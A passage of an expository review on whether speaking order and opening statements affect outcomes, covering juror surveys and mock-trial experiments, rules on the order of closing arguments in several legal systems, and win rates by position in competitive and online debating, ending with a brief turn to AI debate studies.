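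### What the first ballot predicts

Zeisel suspected that lawyers had confused the openings with the jury's first ballot, which nearly always matched the final verdict in the trials that he and Kalven studied. They concluded that deliberation "brings out the picture, but the outcome is pre-determined". By the first ballot, however, jurors have heard all the evidence, the closing arguments and the judge's instructions. It could predict almost every verdict even if no juror had formed an opinion until the last day of the trial.

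Waters and Hans (2009) found a similar pattern in a larger study, *A Jury of One*, which analysed questionnaires from 3,497 jurors who had served in felony trials in Los Angeles, Phoenix, the Bronx and Washington, D.C. Juries convicted 89% of the time when a large majority, such as 8 of 12, first voted to convict, and acquitted 87% of the time when a large majority first voted to acquit.

Kalven and Zeisel's conclusion about deliberation is probably too strong, because juries often discuss the case before they vote. Diamond, in *Truth, Justice, and the Jury* (2003), cites a study in which only 6% of jurors reported a vote within the first 10 minutes. She and her colleagues also videotaped real juries in 50 civil trials in Arizona. Somebody usually called for a vote early, but the jurors often started discussing the evidence instead. The longer the trial, the longer they tended to talk before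 voting. Some jurors may therefore have changed their minds before the first ballot.

### When jurors say they formed an opinion

The 80% figure combines three claims: jurors lean towards one side early, early leanings last, and the opening statements cause the verdict. Jurors could lean early and then change their minds. They could also keep an early leaning for reasons unrelated to the opening statements.

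Waters and Hans asked jurors when they had started leaning towards one side. Only 9% chose the opening statements, while 53% chose the presentation of evidence and 20% chose deliberation. Jurors can't decide before they start to lean, so if these reports are accurate, at most 9% decided during the openings. The researchers did not ask when jurors made up their minds, because their advisers feared that the answers might lead to challenges to verdicts. But 62% of jurors said they had switched the side they leaned towards at least once, most commonly during deliberation, when 24% switched.

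Hannaford-Agor, Hans and colleagues (2000), in *The Timing of Opinion Formation by Jurors in Civil Cases*, asked 1,385 jurors from 172 Arizona civil trials when they began to form an opinion, whether and when they changed it, and when they made up their minds. According to Waters and Hans's summary of the results, jurors most often started leaning during the plaintiff's evidence, the defence's evidence or deliberation, each chosen by 19–24% of jurors. Deliberation was by far the most common time to decide, at 46%.

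The more educated jurors in that study started leaning earlier than others, but they also changed their minds more often and decided later. So an early leaning is weak evidence that a juror has stopped listening. Arizona had recently begun letting civil jurors discuss the evidence during the trial, so the timing might differ in courts that make jurors wait until deliberations.

*Beyond Fantasy and Nightmare* (Diamond, 2006) reports a smaller interview study by Valerie Hans and Krista Sweigart, in which 63% of civil jurors said they were still neutral after the openings. Up to 37% may therefore have felt drawn to one side, compared with 9% in the felony study. The wording of the questions could explain the gap, since a juror might feel drawn to a lawyer's account without counting that as leaning towards a verdict.

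These jurors all described their thinking after the trial. Once they know the verdict, they may remember having favoured it from the start, which would make early leaning seem more common than it was. But trial judges tell jurors not to form opinions early, so some may be reluctant to admit they did. Researchers can't tell how far these biases cancel out. Even so, if 80% of felony jurors really decided during the opening statements, then at least 71% of all jurors must have wrongly said they started leaning later.

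### How much jurors think the speeches matter

Frank and Morera surveyed 955 people who had served on Florida juries in 2003 and 2004, about four fifths of them in criminal cases. Jurors said whether they agreed that each side's opening and closing was persuasive, and whether they agreed that it was important to their final decision. The table shows the percentages who agreed.

| Speech | Persuasive | Important to their decision |
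|---|---|---|
| Plaintiff's or prosecution's opening | 70% | 20% |
| Defence's opening | 62% | 20% |
| Plaintiff's or prosecution's closing | 54% | 42% |
| Defence's closing | 53% | 46% |

Few jurors called the openings important, and Frank and Morera think the most likely reason is that the speeches were unpersuasive. Their own results contradict this, because most jurors found the openings persuasive, and more so than the closings. Perhaps jurors found an opening convincing but waited to see whether the evidence supported it.

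Jurors may also underestimate the effect of an opening. Jurors in Hans and Sweigart's study said the lawyers' speeches gave them a framework for evaluating the case and helped them understand and remember information, but they did not regard this as influence. Under the story model, such a framework could greatly affect the verdict.

About twice as many jurors called the closings important as called the openings important. This could be because later speeches have more influence, or because jurors had heard the closings more recently when they answered. Both sides give a closing, so the difference is little evidence about whether speaking last helps. The sample may also be unrepresentative. Frank and Morera estimate that only 25–30% of jurors replied, though they could not count how many questionnaires the courts had handed out.

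### Tracking opinions during a trial

Researchers can avoid relying on jurors' memories by asking mock jurors for their opinions as a trial unfolds. H. P. Weld and E. R. Danzig did this in a staged trial in 1940. According to a later study of Nevada jurors, quoted by Frank and Morera, the opening by the plaintiff's lawyer gave jurors a framework for believing that the defendant was liable, much as a witness for the plaintiff would have done. Waters and Hans cite the same experiment as evidence that jurors revise their opinions throughout a trial.

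Hughes and Hsiao (1986) tracked jurors' opinions in four simulated cases. Diamond reports that in three of them, jurors were more likely to change the verdict they had favoured after the opening statements than to keep it.

Diamond and her colleagues found much more stability in a simulated death-penalty hearing, published in 1996. They recorded jurors' preferred verdicts after each side's opening, each side's evidence, the closing arguments and the trial judge's instructions. About two thirds of jurors chose a verdict after the prosecutor's opening and never changed it. Another 4% changed after the defence's opening and then kept their new verdict. The remaining 30% changed later, but 12% of all jurors eventually returned to the verdict they had favoured after the openings, so only 18% finished with a different one.

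At the end, 82% of jurors favoured the same verdict as they had after the openings. This is weaker support for the trial lawyers' figure than it seems, because there were only two verdicts to choose from. After the openings, 39% of jurors favoured death, and at the end 48% did. With those percentages, about half of jurors would have given the same answer both times even if their two answers were unrelated.

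Jurors who returned to their first verdict had also been open to changing it. The share favouring a death sentence rose to 54% after the prosecution's expert testified and fell to 43% after the defendant testified. During the hearing, 94% of jurors changed their verdict or their confidence in it. The study stopped before deliberation, when many real jurors say they change their minds.

A death-penalty hearing is an unusual case. Diamond notes that jurors' general views on the death penalty strongly predicted the verdicts they favoured. A firm supporter might choose death after the openings and again at the end without being much influenced by the openings or the evidence.

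### Whether the openings cause the verdict

An early leaning can also last because the opening accurately described the evidence. Suppose the prosecution has a video of a theft that would convince 80 of 100 jurors on its own. The prosecutor describes the video in the opening, and those 80 jurors lean towards guilt. They then watch it and vote to convict. All 80 have kept their early leaning, but they would have voted the same way without an opening statement.

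Zeisel offered much the same explanation. According to *Opening Statements in Complex Business Litigation*, a guide by the law firm Steptoe, he thought that trial victories credited to an opening statement came from the strength of the evidence it previewed. In Diamond and colleagues' death-penalty hearing, the prosecutor previewed his witnesses' evidence accurately and fairly completely, which may be why so many jurors kept the verdict they had chosen after hearing him. An early leaning could also help sustain itself by distorting how jurors read the evidence, as in Carlson and Russo's experiments. Tracking jurors' opinions cannot show which explanation is right.

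In real trials, the quality of the opening statement seems to matter less than the strength of the case. In the felony trials that Waters and Hans studied, the trial judge's rating of the evidence consistently predicted how jurors first voted. A Wisconsin study cited by Frank and Morera found that prosecutors gave better organised and more informative openings than defence lawyers did, but the quality of an opening did not predict who won. In the Nevada study, defence lawyers whose openings jurors rated more highly were less likely to win.

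Frank and Morera found that jurors tended to rate the opening statement of the side they voted for, prosecution or defence, as more persuasive. But jurors gave these ratings after the verdict, so they may have thought better of that side because they had voted for it. A lawyer with strong evidence can also give a more convincing opening, so the ratings could match the verdicts even if the opening changed nobody's mind.

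To test whether an opening statement affects the verdict, researchers need to change the opening and keep the evidence the same. Thomas Pyszczynski, Lawrence Wrightsman and two colleagues did this in 1981. In some versions of their simulated trial, the defence lawyer promised in the opening to call an alibi witness, who never appeared. Diamond reports that mock jurors who heard this promise were less inclined to convict. The defence lost this advantage when the prosecutor pointed out that it had not kept its promise.

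This is good evidence that an opening statement can change jurors' judgments even when no evidence supports it. But in a real trial, the opposing lawyer would usually point out a missing witness, so the effect may be rare. Hastie's small unpublished experiment on opening statements is weak evidence of a broader effect.

The death-penalty hearing also gives a reason to doubt that early leanings favour the side that opens first. Only 39% of jurors favoured death after both openings, so at least a quarter of all jurors must have rejected it after hearing the prosecutor, before the defence had spoken, and never changed their minds.

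## Who opens and closes a trial, and what it changes

In most American criminal trials, the prosecution gives the first opening statement, calls the first witnesses and makes the last speech to the jury. If speaking first and last both help, the prosecution benefits twice. Other countries let the defence speak last, as Minnesota once did. Lawyers have argued for decades about which arrangement is fairer, with little evidence of how much the order changes verdicts.

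### The order of the speeches

Rule 29.1 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure sets the order of closing arguments in US federal courts. The government argues first, the defence replies, and the government rebuts. The Boston Bar Association counts at least ten states where the defence also argues second. It says the prosecution has the last word in every state and federal court, with the possible exception of Vermont. In Massachusetts, for example, each side gives one closing speech, and the defence goes first.

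In England and Wales, Criminal Procedure Rule 25.9 puts the defendant's final speech after the prosecutor's and provides for no rebuttal. English defendants used to have much less opportunity to respond. Until 1836 their lawyers could not make opening or closing statements to the jury, according to Mitchell (2000), in *Why Should the Prosecutor Get the Last Word?*

Germany goes further than England by giving the accused personally the last word. Under section 258 of its Code of Criminal Procedure, the prosecutor argues first and the defence second, and the prosecutor may then reply. The court must then ask the accused for any final comments, even if a defence lawyer has already spoken.

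| Court | Order of the final speeches |
|---|---|
| US federal courts | Government, defence, government |
| Massachusetts | Defence, prosecution |
| California, when the jury chooses between death and prison (1967 ruling) | Prosecution, defence, prosecution, defence |
| England and Wales | Prosecution, defence |
| Germany | Prosecution, defence, optional prosecution reply, accused |

The jury may hear from the judge after the last lawyer has spoken. In England, the judge sums up the evidence after the defence's closing speech. US federal trial judges may instruct the jury before the closing arguments, after them, or both. If the instructions come first, the government's rebuttal is close to the last thing jurors hear before they deliberate.

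The rules for opening statements give the defence more choice. In many American courts it can open straight after the prosecution's opening, wait until the prosecution has presented its evidence, or not open at all. In England, any defence opening speech comes after the prosecution's evidence, but the judge can invite the defence to say briefly at the start what it disputes.

### Why the prosecution speaks last

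The usual reason for letting the prosecution open and close is that it has the burden of proof. It has to prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt, and the defence does not have to prove anything. The prosecution starts because the defence has nothing to answer until it has heard the case. Speaking last is meant to compensate for the burden. *Order of Final Argument in Minnesota Criminal Trials* (Kunkel and Geis, 1958), in a passage that Mitchell quotes, describes the argument that the prosecutor should have the final word because the burden is heavy and the trial judge's instructions emphasise it.

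Mitchell, who spent his career in practice defending criminal cases and admits that he wants the last word, thinks this reasoning suits civil trials better. Criminal law is meant to protect innocent people by making convictions difficult, so he sees no reason to compensate the prosecution for the difficulty. That reasoning also assumes that speaking last helps prosecutors win. If it does, Mitchell says, the rule weakens a protection that the burden of proof is supposed to provide. If it makes no significant difference, he would leave the rule alone.

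Mitchell found that American courts had rejected challenges to the order of arguments since 1823, with little analysis. In 1984 a California appeal court reasoned that the unequal burden of proof shows that the two sides need not have the same procedural rights.

Another reason for allowing a prosecution rebuttal is that the prosecution can correct a misleading defence speech. A convicted defendant can appeal over something improper in the prosecutor's closing, but the prosecution generally can't appeal an acquittal. The Boston Bar Association argues that if the defence spoke last, an improper defence closing would in effect be unreviewable.

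This is a good reason to allow some kind of reply, but a general right to speak last isn't necessary. Minnesota had a narrower rule before 1997. The prosecution could ask to reply if the defence had misstated the law or the facts, or had said something inflammatory or prejudicial, and the reply could address only that statement.

Mitchell also asks whether it matters that prosecutors speak both first and last in closing. Trial lawyers often expect the first speech to be especially valuable because it can give jurors their story of the case. For this reason, Stetson University's *Order as a Form of Persuasion* (2022) calls Engel and colleagues' recency results surprising.

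The prosecution normally calls its witnesses first, so the defence's witnesses are fresher in jurors' minds when they decide. The complaint that prosecutors have both favoured positions doesn't account for this. If recency effects like those in the experiments on late evidence occur in real trials, the order of witnesses helps the defence, which could partly offset the prosecution's advantage from closing last. Nobody has measured which effect is larger in a full trial.

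Going second can also help when jurors have no bias. *The Order of Presentation in Trials* (D'Agostino and Seidmann, 2021) uses game theory to model a trial in which witnesses cannot lie and both sides can call the same ones. In this model, a side may prefer to present second but never first. The jury may prefer a particular side to go first, but only when both sides would rather go second.

Spottswood thinks the party that goes first gains the advantage, and proposes that a neutral person decide the order of the witnesses and write an opening "statement of the dispute" to replace the two sides' opening statements. The parties could agree to change this arrangement. The proposal would prevent either side from framing the case first, but it would also stop lawyers from presenting their evidence as one continuous story.

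### Experiments that changed the procedure

The 1972 experiment by Walker, Thibaut and Andreoli found a recency effect in three of its four conditions. It is useful here because courts normally decide which side goes first, while lawyers mostly decide whether to present their own evidence from weak to strong or from strong to weak.

A lawyer who has to go first therefore can't count on rearranging the evidence to remove the disadvantage. The belief-adjustment model predicts this, because in the model, rearranging one side's evidence doesn't change its combined effect. The fourth condition doesn't necessarily contradict the model, because the effect there may have been real but too small for the experiment to detect.

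Thibaut and Walker's 1975 book, *Procedural Justice*, describes another experiment that found a recency effect. Participants received 50 short factual statements about a case, 25 suggesting that an act was lawful and 25 suggesting that it was unlawful. The researchers varied which set came first and whether one person presented all the statements or a prosecutor and a defender presented one set each. Diamond and Zeisel's 1977 review of the book, also titled *Procedural Justice*, reports that the side presented last had the greater influence.

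Before the case, half the participants heard about a series of similar acts, most of which turned out to be unlawful. This made guilty verdicts more common overall, but the effect was smaller when two opposing presenters gave the facts. Diamond and Zeisel suggest that people discount what they hear from someone they expect to be partisan.

These experiments offer only limited support for a rule about closing arguments. Diamond and Zeisel criticise the book for drawing conclusions about real courts from studies of college students, and call for more representative participants. D. C. Pennington's simulation, which he designed to be more realistic, found primacy instead. The experiments also changed when each side presented its evidence, whereas Rule 29.1 only affects the speeches made after all the evidence is in. Jurors have already heard most of what is in a closing argument, so changing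 the order of the closings would probably have a smaller effect.

In 1985, Gary Wells, Lawrence Wrightsman and Peter Miene studied the timing of the defence's opening statement. In their simulated trial, the defence opened early, opened late or gave no opening. Qiao and Lagnado report that mock jurors were more likely to find the defendant not guilty when the defence presented its case early. The study's title advises defence lawyers not to "wait until the evidence is in".

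This result is not a primacy effect as defined here, although Qiao and Lagnado list it as one. The prosecution still speaks first when the defence opens early. An early defence opening lets jurors know the defence's account while they listen to the prosecution's witnesses. A juror who has already heard that the eyewitness was standing 60 metres away in the dark will probably listen differently when that witness testifies.

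The early opening helped the defence more, which also goes against a simple recency effect. Under such an effect, jurors should remember a delayed opening better, because it comes closer to the verdict and directly before the defence's own evidence.

Defence lawyers still have reasons to wait. They can hear the prosecution's evidence first, and are less likely to promise something they can't deliver, like the missing alibi witness in the 1981 experiment. An experiment that assigns the timing at random also can't show whether lawyers who choose to wait are making a mistake, because their cases may be unusual.

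D'Agostino and Seidmann model the presentation of evidence rather than opening statements. They find that letting a side decide whether to go first after seeing which witnesses are available benefits neither that side nor the jury. This may be because the choice itself reveals information, since a jury that knows a side could have gone first might wonder why it did not.

### Adding instructions and deliberation

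*Juror Reactions to Attorneys at Trial* (Diamond, Casper and colleagues, 1996) reports a more realistic experiment, which included opening statements, closing arguments, the trial judge's instructions and deliberation. The researchers showed videotaped trials to 1,925 people called for jury service in Cook County, Illinois. Some watched a dispute over damages for price-fixing, and others a death-penalty hearing. Each video lasted about 75 minutes, and professional actors played the lawyers, the witnesses and the trial judge. After everyone had voted individually, the researchers selected juries at random to deliberate for up to 75 minutes.

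The researchers varied the expert testimony and the instructions but kept the order of the speeches the same, so their results can't show whether the prosecution benefits from speaking last. They do show how often jurors mentioned a lawyer, which was 379 times in 94 recorded deliberations, or about four times per jury. Only 25 of those comments were personal reactions to a lawyer. Comments about the trial lawyers were more often about evidence or an argument that the lawyer had raised.

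The closing arguments may have had more influence than the count reflects. Diamond and colleagues point out that it would miss a lawyer's argument if a juror repeated it without saying where it came from.

The same method could test speaking order if researchers filmed the closings once and edited them into different sequences. Measuring the effect on jury verdicts precisely would be expensive, though, because it would take many juries. Diamond and colleagues had 34 juries in the death-penalty case, and with 17 in each order, the margin of error on the difference in verdicts would be about plus or minus 34 percentage points. Jurors' individual votes before deliberation would give a much more precise estimate. Splitting the 696 eligible jurors evenly would reduce the margin to about 7 points, but the comparison would then leave out deliberation, which is part of what makes the study realistic.

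### When a state changes its rule

Minnesota has changed its rule several times. Under its 1953 statute, the prosecution gave its final argument first and the defendant went last. By the mid-1990s the prosecution could reply, but only with the trial judge's permission and only to an improper or inaccurate statement. In 1997 the legislature dropped the permission requirement but kept the limits on what the prosecution could say, according to Minnesota House Research's *Order of final argument; report on prosecutorial rebuttals* (1999). A 1999 act gave the prosecution what the Minnesota House of Representatives called an "unqualified right" to rebut. That right remains in Minnesota Statutes' *Order of Final Argument* (2024).

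No field study appears to have isolated the effect of these changes on verdicts, though they could have provided a natural experiment, since the same state's courts gave the last word to different sides in different years. In 1997 the legislature asked the state's Supreme Court for a report on rebuttals, but not for a comparison of conviction rates. According to Minnesota House Research, the report was to cover how many rebuttals prosecutors requested, how many the courts allowed, and the circumstances in which they did not allow them.

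If juries convicted 60% of defendants when the prosecution spoke last and 55% when the defence did, such a comparison would need about 1,500 trials under each rule to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Collecting that many could take years, during which sentencing laws, policing and the mix of crimes might also change. Other court procedures were changing at the time too, as the Minnesota Supreme Court (2000) issued amended rules of criminal procedure for trials starting on or after 14 March 2000. Comparing Minnesota with neighbouring states over the same years would help account for national trends, but not for other changes specific to Minnesota.

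Prosecutors might also respond to the new rule by taking different cases to trial, which could hide its effect on the conviction rate. In a hypothetical court with 100 trials a year, 50 are strong cases with an 80% chance of conviction and 50 are weak ones with a 40% chance, so the expected conviction rate is 60%. The prosecution then loses its rebuttal, and the chance of conviction falls by 5 percentage points in every case. If prosecutors drop 20 of the weak cases, 80 trials remain and 48 of them are expected to end in conviction. The rate is still 60%, even though every remaining case is harder for the prosecution to win.

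Even a perfect before-and-after study of a state that gave the prosecution a rebuttal would not measure the effect of order alone. A rebuttal lets the prosecution speak last, but it also adds a speech, which gives the prosecution more time and a chance to answer the defence. A study of a state that switched from the Massachusetts sequence to the English one would come closer, because each side would still speak once.

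Comparing trials under a single rule doesn't isolate the effect of speaking last, as Florida shows. Its Supreme Court applied a rule in 1972 that gave the concluding argument to defendants who offered no testimony except their own. The Boston Bar Association now lists Florida among the states that follow federal practice. Researchers could compare old Florida trials in which the defence spoke last with those in which the prosecution did, but the defendants in the first group had called no other witnesses. Some may have had nobody to call, and others may have thought the prosecution's case too weak to need an answer. Either circumstance could be linked to a different conviction rate, regardless of who spoke last.

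### Comparing countries

Conviction rates depend heavily on which cases reach trial, so comparing rates in the United States, where the prosecution speaks last, with those in Germany, where the accused does, would not isolate the effect of speaking last.

Two countries can have different conviction rates at trial even if the order of speeches has no effect, if guilty pleas avoid trial in only one of them. Suppose each country charges 1,000 people, of whom 900 admit guilt and 100 contest the charges, and courts in both convict 60 of the 100. In the first country, the 900 who plead guilty are not tried, so the conviction rate at trial is 60%. In the second, every case goes to trial, so the rate is 96%, even if defendants there have the last word.

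American and German trials also differ in who decides them. American juries consist of ordinary citizens who hear one case and give no reasons for their verdict. In Germany, professional judges decide some cases alone and others with lay judges, and the court must explain its verdict in writing.

Scholars also disagree about how much the last word matters in continental Europe. Mitchell notes that European commentators have called the American order unfair. He argues that a final chance to respond is more important in Europe because a court there all but presumes the defendant guilty once the investigators have completed their file. Diamond and Zeisel think writers exaggerate the differences between the two systems. They point out that European trials also have opposing lawyers who suggest evidence and can question witnesses, although the trial judge does most of the questioning.

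Diamond and Zeisel also note that a European criminal trial begins with the court questioning the defendant. A defendant who answers can speak before the witnesses as well as after the lawyers. A lower conviction rate could come from speaking early, speaking last or both, and the national figures would not show which.

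## Speaking position and win rates in competitive debating

Student debating tournaments avoid some of the problems of comparing courts. Teams argue both sides of a question over a weekend, judges decide dozens of debates under the same rules, and many organisers publish the results. But most debating formats give each side a fixed place in the order of speeches, so a side's win rate reflects both its speaking position and everything else that makes that side easier or harder to argue.

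### Who opens and who closes

The motion is the statement being debated. Depending on the format, debaters call the side that supports it the government, proposition, affirmative or pro, and the side that opposes it the opposition, negative or con.

| Format | First speech | Last speech |
|---|---|---|
| British Parliamentary | Opening government | Closing opposition |
| World Schools | Proposition | Proposition |
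| US policy debate | Affirmative | Affirmative |
| Lincoln-Douglas | Affirmative | Affirmative |
| Public Forum | Either side | The side that did not open |

In British Parliamentary, the format of the world championship for universities, four teams of two compete, with two teams on each side. The opening government and opening opposition alternate for four speeches, then the closing government and closing opposition alternate for four more. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2022), in *Online Appendix for "Self-Persuasion"*, list each speaker's duties. For example, the opening government defines the motion, and the closing government must support the opening government's case and add a new argument. Judges rank the four teams, which earn 3, 2, 1 and 0 points, so the average is always 1.5.

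World Schools debates have two teams of three, and each team gives three main speeches, as *An overview and comparison of contemporary debate formats* explains. Each team then gives a short reply speech, in reverse order, so the opposition gives the last main speech and the first reply back to back, and the proposition speaks last.

US policy debate has a similar reversal. Under the National Speech & Debate Association's *High School Unified Manual* (2025), the negative gives an eight-minute speech and then a five-minute rebuttal, with only a short cross-examination in between. The affirmative has five minutes to answer both, but also gives the last speech. In Lincoln-Douglas, which has one debater on each side, the affirmative speaks three times and the negative twice, and each side gets 13 minutes in total. In all three formats, the affirmative speaks both first and last, as the American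 prosecutor does in closing arguments. Its win rate therefore reflects the combined value of the two positions, not the value of either one alone.

In Public Forum, the teams toss a coin before every round. The winner chooses either the side to argue or the speaking order, and the loser makes the other choice, so either side can open. Both teams get the same number of speeches of the same length. The coin-toss rule is in the September 2025 version of the manual, which the association's *Rules, Forms & Manuals* page still listed as current in May 2026.

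### British Parliamentary results

The results below come from two sources. *Motion Statistics*, the results page of a 2021 tournament, gives the average points for each position in two rounds of 26 debates. *Debatrix* (Liang, Ye and colleagues, 2024) counts the winners of 22 knockout debates from major championships. Sixteen of those debates had two winners because two teams advanced.

| | Opening government | Opening opposition | Closing government | Closing opposition |
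|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 tournament, round 1 (average points) | 1.58 | 1.38 | 1.50 | 1.54 |
| 2021 tournament, round 2 (average points) | 1.08 | 1.81 | 1.23 | 1.88 |
| Knockout debates (wins) | 8 | 16 | 8 | 6 |

In round 2, the figures for both opposition teams are well above those for both government teams. The opening opposition did much better than the closing government despite speaking earlier, so the figures do not rise from left to right, as they would if speaking later helped and nothing else mattered.

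The motion seems to explain some of this. In round 1 the teams debated whether advertising is a better way to fund the media than subscriptions, and the government teams averaged 0.08 points more than the opposition teams. In round 2 the government teams argued for a world in which supreme court justices remain anonymous, and averaged 0.70 points less. Each gap has a margin of error of about 0.50 points. The order of speeches was the same in both rounds, so order alone can't explain the opposition's large gain in round 2.

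In British Parliamentary debating, each side has an opening team and a closing team, so the two positions can be compared with the side held constant. Over the two rounds, closing teams averaged about 0.08 points more than opening teams on the same side, with a margin of error of 0.35. This estimate is too imprecise to rule out a moderate advantage for either position. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of order, because closing teams have longer to think, but the opening team on their side may already have used the best arguments.

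The knockout debates don't support a last-speaker advantage. The closing opposition speaks last and had the fewest wins, with 6. If position had no effect, a team in any one position would usually win between 5 and 14 of these debates, so chance could explain the closing opposition's 6 but is a less likely explanation for the opening opposition's 16. However, Liang and colleagues could use only debates with complete recordings, and 22 debates is a small sample for comparing four positions.

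*Comparing experienced judges and lay judges* describes a more careful study, from an invitational tournament in 2014. Sixteen leading teams each met every other team once, over 20 debates. Panels of experienced judges decided the results, while panels of three volunteers with no debating background watched the same debates and ranked the teams separately. With both kinds of judge, closing opposition teams tended to do better and opening government teams worse, and the pattern was stronger among the volunteers. The same pattern appeared in seven earlier years of the tournament and at the 2014 world championship.

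The article concludes that the pattern comes from how the positions relate to an audience rather than from habits experienced judges have picked up. The volunteers' rankings are reasonable evidence for this, but weaker than they look, because both panels heard the same speeches. If the closing opposition teams happened to speak well in those 20 debates, both panels would have ranked them higher. An average from 20 debates also has a margin of error of about half a point. The results from earlier years and the world championship are better evidence that the pattern itself is real.

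A stable opposition advantage could come from the side being argued, the speaking order, or both. Arguing against a motion may be easier, since the opposition can win by finding a serious flaw in the government's proposal. The opposition may also benefit from replying, because it speaks immediately after the government in each half of the debate. British Parliamentary debates always use this order, so more results would measure the combined advantage more precisely but would not separate the two effects.

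A tendency for better teams to pick the easier side can't explain the results in tournaments that assign sides at random. In the tournaments that Schwardmann and colleagues studied, the organisers assigned sides this way in each round, and debaters on the two sides had nearly the same average experience and past success.

### Policy debate

Policy teams argue both sides during a season, so each team's results on the two sides can be compared. *Topic side bias* (2009), a post on a debating blog, subtracted each American college team's win rate on the negative from its win rate on the affirmative. This largely cancels out differences in team strength, because a stronger team should win more often on both sides. The average difference was statistically significant in every full season the post examined except 2006–07.

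In that season and the one before, less experienced teams did better on the negative, while more experienced teams did relatively better on the affirmative. The speech times may explain this. An inexperienced affirmative team may fail to answer the negative's two consecutive speeches in five minutes and have little left to defend in the final speech. An experienced team may manage to answer them and then benefit from the last word. The post doesn't test this explanation, and there was no pattern as clear in other years.

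These groups also affect the overall figure because the post's method gives each team equal weight, although the most active half of the teams took part in 83% of all rounds in 2008–09. Suppose 80 beginner teams debate 5 rounds each and do 10 points worse on the affirmative, while 20 experienced teams debate 40 rounds each and do 10 points better. The average team does 6 points worse on the affirmative, but if each round counts equally, the affirmative is ahead by about 3 points. Something like this happened in 2006–07, when the post's method suggested a negative advantage although the affirmative had won more debates.

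Neither calculation isolates the effect of speaking order, because the affirmative opened and closed all of these debates. The affirmative also opens and closes in Lincoln-Douglas debate. According to UNLV, Craig Hennigan and Dillon Brouwer of its communication studies department have compiled twelve years of results from the college version to see whether one side has an advantage overall or on particular topics. A dataset that large can reveal a small advantage for one side, but not how much of it comes from speaking order.

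### Written debates on debate.org

The largest set of results comes from debate.org, a website where two users posted alternating written arguments and other users voted. Liu, Liu and He (2024), in *An Empirical Analysis on Large Language Models in Debate Evaluation*, used these votes to test language models as judges. They kept debates of three to five rounds, excluded any with a forfeit, and counted a side as the winner only if it led by more than two votes. Con won 63.1% of three-round debates, 55.1% of four-round debates and 62.1% of five-round debates.

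Liu, Liu and He think that Con probably won more often because it frequently had the last word. They also report that the side that spoke last won 67.5% of 6,058 debates, a figure with a margin of error of about 1 point. If speaking order explained the whole advantage, the recency effect would be 35 percentage points, larger than the 26 points Engel and colleagues found when they reversed the order of the evidence in their theft case.

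Always picking Con as the winner would have been right 55–63% of the time, depending on the length of the debate, and always picking the last speaker would have been right more often. The two rules give different answers only when Pro spoke last, so if both sets of figures cover the same debates, Pro must have won most of the debates in which it spoke last. In that case, Con's success wasn't only due to arguing against the motion.

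How much of the last speakers' advantage was due to their side depends on how often each side closed. If Con won 60% of all debates and closed 80% of them, a 67.5% win rate for last speakers means that Con won about 67% of the debates it closed and Pro about 69%, so the side would hardly matter. If Con closed only 60% of the debates, it would have won about 73% of those it closed and Pro about 59%, so Con would have an advantage apart from speaking last.

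Debaters were not randomly assigned to speak last, however. On debate.org, one user posted a challenge, and the user who accepted it normally spoke second. A skilled debater could accept only challenges with badly worded motions or weak opponents. Last speakers would then win more often even if the order had no effect on voters. The last speaker could also use the final post to make new claims that the opponent could not answer.

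Voters on debate.org chose which debates to read, and may not have read every round. Someone who skims a long debate and finishes with the last post could favour its author for that reason alone. A tournament judge has to hear every speech, so the effect may not be the same size at tournaments.

The definition of a winner probably also exaggerates the effect, because it excludes close debates. Suppose the two cases are equally good and each voter independently has a 56% chance of favouring the last speaker. The last speaker then wins 56% of debates decided by one vote. Among those decided by three votes, the odds are (0.56/0.44)³, or about 2.1 to 1, so the last speaker wins about 67%. A small leaning in individual voters can therefore produce a figure like the one Liu, Liu and He report. In practice one side often has the better case, which would reduce the exaggeration.

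Con was also ahead on DebateArt, a similar website where voters must explain their decisions and moderators check the votes. In a sample of 100 debates that Liang and colleagues collected, Con won 56, Pro won 37 and 7 were ties. Con also won the language category, which covers legibility and conduct, in 25 debates to Pro's 9, with 66 ties. Going last should make little difference to how clearly someone writes or how well they behave, so perhaps better debaters tended to argue Con, or perhaps voters who preferred Con's arguments also favored it in the other categories.

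### Why the coin toss is not enough

Public Forum comes closest to separating the effect of side from the effect of speaking order, because pro speaks first in some debates and con in others. A researcher could compare the same side's results when it spoke first and when it spoke second. There appear to be no published win rates by speaking order, only advice from coaches and debaters.

Much of that advice favours speaking second. *The Other Side of the Coin (Flip)*, an article for debate coaches, describes teams that win the toss and eagerly choose to go second. It argues that judges should expect the second team's rebuttal to answer every opposing argument, to balance the advantage of having the last word. Caspar Arbeeny of Case Western Reserve University gives a different reason for going second, which is extra preparation time. While the second team's opening speaker reads out a prepared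 four-minute speech, the other partner can prepare a response to the first team's case, which they have already heard. This would help the team even if the judge had no bias.

Teams' choices after the toss can also hide the effect of speaking order. Suppose everyone agrees that con is the easier side of a motion and that speaking second is an advantage. If the team that wins the toss chooses con, its opponent will choose to speak second, and if it chooses to speak second, its opponent will choose con. Con speaks first either way, so side and order are as completely linked as they are in policy debate.

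The results could then be misleading. Suppose con would win 60% of debates averaged over the two orders, and speaking first lowers a team's chance of winning by 5 percentage points. If con speaks first in the debates that take place, it wins 55% of them. Teams speaking second win only 45%, so speaking second looks like a disadvantage. The comparison is possible only because some teams disagree about which side or position is better, and those teams may be unusual in other ways.

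### What a clean test would require

A Public Forum tournament could separate the effect of speaking order from the effect of side by deciding each with its own coin toss instead of letting teams choose. Each motion would then be debated in all four combinations, and the difference between a side's win rates when speaking first and second would not depend on how strong that side was. Organisers would also need to assign judges without regard to order and report every debate, including the close ones.

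If the second team's true win rate were 55%, 10 points higher than the first team's, the test would need about 780 debates to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If it were 52.5%, the test would need over 3,000. A large tournament with 200 teams and six rounds has 600 debates, so data from several tournaments could be enough to detect the larger effect, and data from a busy season might be enough for the smaller one.

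This test would measure the total effect of speaking second, including the extra preparation and the chance to reply. Fixing the speeches in advance would isolate the judges' bias, but that is difficult when each speech answers the one before it.

Repeating a debate between the same two teams is also hard, because they remember each other's arguments. AI debaters can start again without that memory. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025), for example, each debater argued both stances and opened the debate at least once.

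## AI debates judged by people

Researchers could measure the effect of speaking position more cleanly with AI debaters than in any student tournament. Most studies with human judges instead test whether a person who reads both sides picks the right answer, and they usually randomise position so that its effect averages out. Liu and colleagues compared positions in a study of detective stories and found that the first speaker did much better. The belief-adjustment model predicts the opposite for a judge who updates after every speech, but the study's design allows another explanation for the result.

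### What the belief-adjustment model predicts

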